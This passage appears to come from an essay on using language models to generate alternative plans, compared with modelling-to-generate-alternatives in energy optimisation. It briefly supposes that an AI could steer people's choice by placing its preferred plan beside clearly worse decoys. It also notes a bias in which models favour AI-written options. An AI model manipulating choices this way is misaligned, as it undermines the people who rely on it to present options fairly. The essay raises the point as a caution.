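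Differences between AI outputs are also harder to measure than differences between MGA plans. Two plans differ when their decision variables do, but two paragraphs can use different words to recommend the same thing. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) warns that texts can also score as similar but contain different information. *MemBubble* (2026) uses a more practical test, which counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this test, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. Someone still has to judge what would benefit the reader, which depends on what that reader cares about.

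A language model's list of plans also can't show that a technology is a must-have, whereas minimizing that technology in an energy model can. Even if all ten plans on the list use wind, an eleventh might not.

Finally, the system that writes the options can influence which one people choose. Drexler's approach removes the incentive to oversell each plan, but a system could still describe every plan honestly and place its preferred one beside two that are clearly worse. Using another AI system to screen the options may add another bias. In the study of moral dilemmas, 15 language models chose the added options 41% of the time when humans had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had, whereas people chose both at about the same rate. The human and AI options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap.

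Some of these problems are smaller if a language model helps write the optimization model and a solver produces the plans. *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* (2026) recommends generating several candidate models from a problem description, because no single one is sure to be reliable. Each plan would then have an explicit cost, and an analyst could run MGA on each model. People could also see which objectives the models include and add others. AI can help suggest objectives, but a study described in INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* recommends that experts refine the list to make sure it is complete.
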